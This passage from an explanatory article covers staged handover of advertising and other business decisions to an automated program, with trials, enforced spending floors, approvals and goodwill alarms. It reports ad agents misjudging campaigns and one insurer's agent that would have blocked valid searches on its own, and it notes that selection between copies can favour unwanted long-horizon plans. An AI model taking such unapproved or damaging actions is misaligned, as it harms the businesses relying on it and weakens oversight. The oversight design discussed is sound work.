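A basic learning method behaved as expected, but programs often cooperated when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that cooperated in one round was more likely to have cooperated in the previous round, so it tended to score well and spread. The discount factor inside each copy was still 0, but selection between copies favoured behaviour that increased later rewards.

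Cooperation also persisted without selection between copies. Q-learning, another common method, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, the round was often already good because it had cooperated before. It wrongly credited the good result to its current choice.

On a simulated news site, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program between several copies of its environment so that it wouldn't benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely solved the problem in simple tests but didn't work on the news site.

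Some accidental foresight might help the retailer, because it could lead the program to keep the advertising. But the retailer couldn't rely on it, and the same process could favour unwanted plans. For example, if the retailer runs ten versions of the program and copies the most profitable one each quarter, it is selecting for results over a quarter, even if each version looks only one month ahead. The retailer should therefore run tests like these on the whole procedure, including how it chooses between versions.

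### Matching the remedy to the activity

The retailer can use different remedies for different decisions. Search ads on its own name probably build no stock, so a short window is enough. A price suits brand advertising because the retailer can survey awareness and estimate how fast it fades, and it can add a floor to protect the estate agents' recommendations. For the vans, a fixed service schedule is simpler than a price, since the manufacturer already recommends one and a ruined engine is expensive.

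Customer service needs a floor at first, such as a maximum waiting time, because nobody yet knows how quickly customers' trust fades. The retailer could replace the floor with a price once it has measured this. Requiring a person's approval makes most sense for cuts to research into new furniture, because the benefits of that research take years to appear and an experienced designer can probably judge a proposed cut better than any measure the program could use.

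The retailer should then test the complete objective in both simulated worlds. A price of $20 prevents the harmful cut in world A, but in world B, where advertising does nothing, the same price makes the program keep the full budget and miss $3.6 million in savings over three years. The retailer still needs the regional trial to set the price, because no choice of objective reveals which world it is in.

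## Handing over control in stages and watching for late damage

The retailer can use the regional trial to put a price on goodwill, but the trial can't show how the program will behave once it controls a real budget. The retailer can limit the damage from a mistake by handing over one kind of decision at a time. Before handing over the next, it should wait long enough for any harm from the last one to show up.

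### Which decisions to hand over first

How much freedom to give a program is a separate question from how capable it is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, from operating the agent to only observing it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also has five levels, and at the first one where agents act, their actions must remain supervised, interruptible and reversible. That standard permits an agent that saves changes to a code archive but not one that controls a chemical process.

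Reversibility is harder to judge in a business, because restoring a television budget takes seconds but doesn't bring back lost goodwill. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists reversibility as a risk factor but not how late the harm appears, though IMDA calls the list non-exhaustive. Dayos, a company in the guidance, scored its IT requests by severity, reversibility and how easily a person could oversee them. Its agent now handles the safest 60 percent alone, needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent, and doesn't touch the rest. Under the same scoring, someone could easily put an advertising budget in the safest group.

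The retailer can rank the program's decisions by how late the harm would appear and what it would take to restore the stock.

| Decision | When harm would show | What undoing it takes | Program's first role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids on searches for the retailer's name | Days to weeks | Restoring the bid | Acts within limits |
| Bids on searches such as "buy sofa" | Weeks for first orders, years for repeat orders | Restoring the bid and winning back lost customers | Acts within limits, after the first grant goes well |
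| Discounts | Months, as customers learn to wait for offers | Months at full price | Proposes, and a person approves |
| Television budget | Half of it after 14 months | More than a year of renewed spending | Acts in a few regions only |
| Van servicing | Months, then quickly | Sometimes a new engine | None, because the schedule is fixed |
| Research into new furniture | Years | Years | Forecasts only |

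GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, followed a similar order. According to IMDA, GovTech gave its own staff AI coding agents in October 2025, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It was beginning to extend the agents to other agencies in 2026, after adding central monitoring and other controls.

Several proposals give an agent more authority only when evidence supports it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent to a new employee, who starts with supervised or reversible duties. Under *Soei* (2026), a coding agent moves up a level when its test results are good enough and automatically moves down if they worsen.

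These schemes suit work where mistakes surface quickly. A program that stopped television ads would show excellent results for 14 months and be given more control. People also supervise less closely as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding tool approve all its actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The retailer should therefore base each increase in the program's control on the condition of the stocks and the time elapsed, as well as on profit.

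If the program keeps learning, its good record may reflect the behaviour of an earlier version. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats whether to activate a learned change and how much authority to give the changed system as separate decisions. After a major update, the retailer could once again restrict the program to proposing changes until it repasses the simulated tests.

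### How long each trial should last

A trial has to run longer than the delay it is meant to reveal. For delays that appear in sales records, its length can be measured in conversion cycles, the time customers usually take to buy after clicking an ad. Google's *Finding success with Smart Bidding* advises advertisers to disregard the first two weeks of a bidding test, or the first three conversion cycles if that is longer, and then run it undisturbed for about another month. Google suggests waiting one or two cycles before judging a changed target in an existing campaign. Google's *About bid strategy learning in Search Ads 360* recommends waiting two or three after a significant change of strategy.

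If the retailer's customers take six weeks to order a sofa, three cycles take 18 weeks and the whole test lasts just over five months. Rework's *AI in the Paid Ads Manager Workflow*, a software vendor's guide, advises companies that sell to other businesses against fully automated campaigns if a sale takes longer than 30 days, because the results arrive too late for the algorithm to learn from them.

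Five months is still far too short for television, because only 23 percent of the eventual loss would have appeared by then. The retailer therefore needs the twelve-month regional trial. No practical trial is long enough for customer service, so the floor there should stay until the retailer finds an early measure that predicts lost trust.

The program also has to keep the same policy throughout the trial. If it changes its television plan every month, a year-long trial produces only one month of evidence about each of twelve plans.

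### What went wrong with advertising agents in 2026

Agents can misjudge a campaign even when the delay is only a few weeks. Google warns that recent results look worse than they are because spending appears immediately and in full, while sales can appear up to 90 days after the click. Suppose a retailer spends $10,000 on a campaign that eventually brings 20 orders, a cost of $500 per order. If only eight orders have arrived after two weeks, the cost per order appears to be $1,250, and an agent could cut a good campaign.

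AdSpyder's advertising agent lets users judge campaigns over 7, 14 or 30 days, or over a period they choose. It also allows for a conversion delay, which AdSpyder says is typically one to three days. That delay may suit cheap goods, but the furniture retailer would have to enter a much longer one itself.

Many companies never connect an AI agent's work with resulting sales. Rijo (2026), in *74% of marketers can't track if AI agent leads become sales*, reports on a survey of 451 US marketers by Invoca, which sells software for tracking such leads. Only 19 percent of those running AI agents sent the outcomes back to advertising platforms. Without those outcomes, the platforms' bidding programs have to learn from enquiries, whether or not anyone buys.

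False alarms are another common complaint. Newman (2026), in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, lists noisy alerts, confident mistakes and late conversions among the main difficulties. In Levelbrook's *The Number Was Green, So the Agent Stayed Quiet* (2026), a developer warns that a language model given six orders to analyse will confidently explain why a channel underperformed. With so few orders, chance alone can often explain the result. If a channel averages eight orders a week, the count in a given week will typically differ from that average by about three.

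The developer added a gate that makes the agent give no verdict when it has too little data. In one case, the agent gave no verdict even though ads returned $3.11 per dollar against a target of $3.00. The gate is a sensible protection against noise, but not against late harm, because a campaign can have thousands of orders this month and still lose sales next year.

Confidence scores have the same weakness. In Optmyzr's *Can AI Agents Really Manage Google Ads Accounts* (2026), Nils Rooijmans, who runs an agency that manages Google ads, described a car insurer's agent that finds irrelevant searches and blocks them itself if its confidence is above 85 percent. It once proposed blocking searches about the Kia K3 on the assumption that cheap cars weren't worth insuring, but the client was happy to insure them. If the block had gone through, the insurer would have had no record of the customers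 it was missing. Rooijmans now gives each agent a single job until its written procedures prove reliable.

### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction to stay within budget works only if the agent follows it. Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, calls this a request, unlike a spending cap in the ad-buying platform, which holds even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. Brinsa applies the same distinction to human approval, which is a control only if a campaign can't go live before the person approves it.

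IMDA also prefers limits built into the system over written instructions, especially for risky actions. In an example from its guidance, Terminal 3 sets a maximum total payment before each monthly run of its payroll agent. Hardware outside the agent blocks any payment that exceeds that limit.

The retailer's program does its damage by spending too little on television, and a cap can't prevent that because even zero spending satisfies it. The retailer therefore also needs an enforced minimum and an approval step for large decreases. If the advertising platform can't enforce a minimum, the retailer can keep the television contract outside the program's control.

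Limits on individual changes aren't enough, because changes accumulate. A program allowed to cut a budget by 20 percent a week can remove almost 95 percent of it in a quarter. At 10 percent a month, it can remove 72 percent in a year. The retailer should also limit the total change over the whole trial period.

### An alarm for lost goodwill

Suppose the program stops all brand advertising despite these precautions. In the goodwill example, the retailer's income before advertising costs is normally $500,000 a month. Assume it varies randomly with a standard deviation of $40,000, so about two-thirds of months are within $40,000 of normal.

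One possible alarm goes off when a single month is two standard deviations, or $80,000, below normal. Another adds up the shortfalls since the cut. Good and bad luck partly cancel over several months, so the total for n months has a standard deviation of $40,000 · √n, and this alarm goes off at

total shortfall = $80,000 · √n

Income first falls in the month after advertising is cut, so each row below describes the month following the stated number of months without advertising.

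| Months without advertising | Expected shortfall that month | Expected total shortfall | Total that sets off the alarm | Profit after advertising costs (it was $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $28,500 | $58,000 | $138,600 | $171,500 |
| 6 | $53,000 | $193,300 | $196,000 | $147,000 |
| 7 | $60,300 | $253,700 | $211,700 | $139,700 |
| 10 | $80,300 | $475,200 | $253,000 | $119,700 |

The running total reaches its alarm threshold by month 7, while the single-month figure doesn't reach its own until month 10. Profit is still above its old level at both dates because the $100,000 saved on advertising is more than the lost income, so the alarm has to be based on income before advertising costs. Each month of delay eventually costs the retailer a net $100,000, so using the running total saves about $300,000.

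These dates can vary by chance. The running total has a 65 percent chance of being past its threshold in month 7 and a 96 percent chance in month 10. The single-month alarm has only a 50 percent chance of going off in month 10.

The calculation also assumes that the retailer knows its normal income exactly, has removed seasonal swings, and changes nothing else. If the retailer estimates normal income from the previous 12 months, the running total reaches its threshold in month 8 instead of month 7. If half of each month's random deviation carries over into the next month, the total reaches the threshold in month 9.

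#### What to do when it goes off

If advertising did nothing, the single-month alarm would still have a 24 percent chance of going off at least once in a year, and the running-total alarm about 10 percent. With a running total for each of five activities, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. An alarm should therefore stop further cuts and start an investigation, but not restore the budget automatically.

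A correct alarm shows that income has fallen, but it doesn't prove that the cut was a mistake. The running total would also reach the alarm threshold in month 7 at a decay rate of 10 percent, where the advertising only breaks even. The retailer still has to work out whether the lost income will exceed the savings.

#### Why a holdout group gives an earlier warning

Comparing regions with a holdout group removes variation that all regions share, such as changes in the housing market. Suppose the program stops television ads in 16 of the 20 regions and the other four keep them. With the 3 percent regional variation assumed earlier, the typical error of the comparison is 1.7 percentage points. After two months the gap is 3.9 percent of income, more than twice that error, so the alarm would go off in month 2 instead of month 7. If regions varied three times as much, the running total of the gaps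 would reach its threshold in month 5.

Cautious changes can make harm harder to see. If the program cuts television spending by a fifth everywhere, the company-wide running total takes 23 months to reach the level that signals harm. Stopping all television ads in four of the 20 regions saves the same amount, and comparing those regions with the other 16 shows the harm in about two months. When the retailer tests a cut, it should limit the number of regions rather than the depth of the cut.

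### Why restoring the budget is slow

After 12 months without advertising, goodwill is about $108,000 a month, or $92,000 below its old level. If the retailer then restores the full budget, the gap shrinks by 5 percent a month:

gap after m months = $92,000 · 0.95^m

After another 12 months, goodwill is still about $50,000 a month below its old level. The retailer could close the gap within that year by spending about $154,000 a month instead of $100,000, but only if the extra dollars worked as well as the usual ones, which they probably wouldn't.

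Restoring the advertising budget would also lower profit at first. The retailer would make about $355,000 in the first year after restoring it, compared with about $993,000 if it left the advertising off and $1.2 million in a normal year. A manager whose bonus depends on annual profit would have a strong reason to leave the cut in place, so the company should agree in advance how it will judge someone who reverses a cut.

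### How much delayed damage is on record

There is little good public evidence of automated systems causing delayed damage to the companies that use them. Rooijmans and Levelbrook describe mistakes that someone could catch within days or weeks, and Brinsa writes about what might go wrong. Facebook's two-year ranking experiment and Google's studies of ad quality come closer, since both involved automated systems whose early results were misleading. But people chose the policies in both cases, and the companies detected the harm because they ran long controlled comparisons.

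Companies without such comparisons may never trace weak sales to a program's decision, and companies that do trace them might not publish the finding. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of how often this damage happens. The argument for staged control rests on the experiments and simulations, and on how slowly stocks such as goodwill recover.

### What waiting costs

Long trials also delay real savings. In world B, where advertising does nothing, the regional trial makes the retailer keep running ads in 16 regions for a year, which costs $960,000. A manager who suspects the ads are worthless can reasonably object to that.

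The answer depends on how likely each world is. Let q be the probability that advertising builds goodwill, as in world A. The three-year results from the simulated tests give these expected gains, in millions of dollars:

stop everywhere at once = 3.6 − 7.2q

run the regional trial first = 2.64 − 2.88q

keep the full budget = 0

The trial is the best choice if q is between about 22 and 92 percent. Below that range, the retailer should stop the ads, and above it, keep them. So the retailer should skip the trial only if it is already fairly sure of the answer. This assumes that the trial gives the right answer and that there are only two possible worlds.

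Faster decisions don't have to wait for the television result. The program can manage search bids after a few months, and a year-long trial of every bid change would waste money. Keeping four regions on the old policy after the wider rollout is also fairly cheap, at $20,000 a month in world B.

The gains from automation can be as poorly measured as the harm. Brinsa describes an agency's pilot of an advertising agent that reportedly improved the cost per booking by about 40 percent. The published account didn't give the number of campaigns, the dates or what the agency compared the result with. Brinsa advises buyers to set a baseline before any pilot, and the retailer needs the same baseline for its alarm.

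### Checklist for whoever signs off

The person who approves each new grant of authority should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Does the company have a list of the stocks these decisions can run down, with a rough decay rate for each?
- Does someone know what it would take to restore each stock, as well as the setting?
- Did this exact version of the program do well in simulated worlds where the cut is harmful and where it is harmless?
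- Will the trial outlast the slowest plausible delay, with no right for anyone to end it early because profits look good?
- Will randomly chosen regions stay on the old policy, with the program unable to change anything there?
- Does the system enforce minimum as well as maximum budgets, and a limit on the total change over the trial?
- Does a large cut wait until a named person approves it?
- Did the company record its normal income and the program's forecasts before the handover?
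- Does the alarm watch income before advertising costs, and does someone outside the program's team receive it?
- Has the company set aside money for a recovery that may last longer than the cut?
- Will the program lose this authority after a major update until it passes the tests again?
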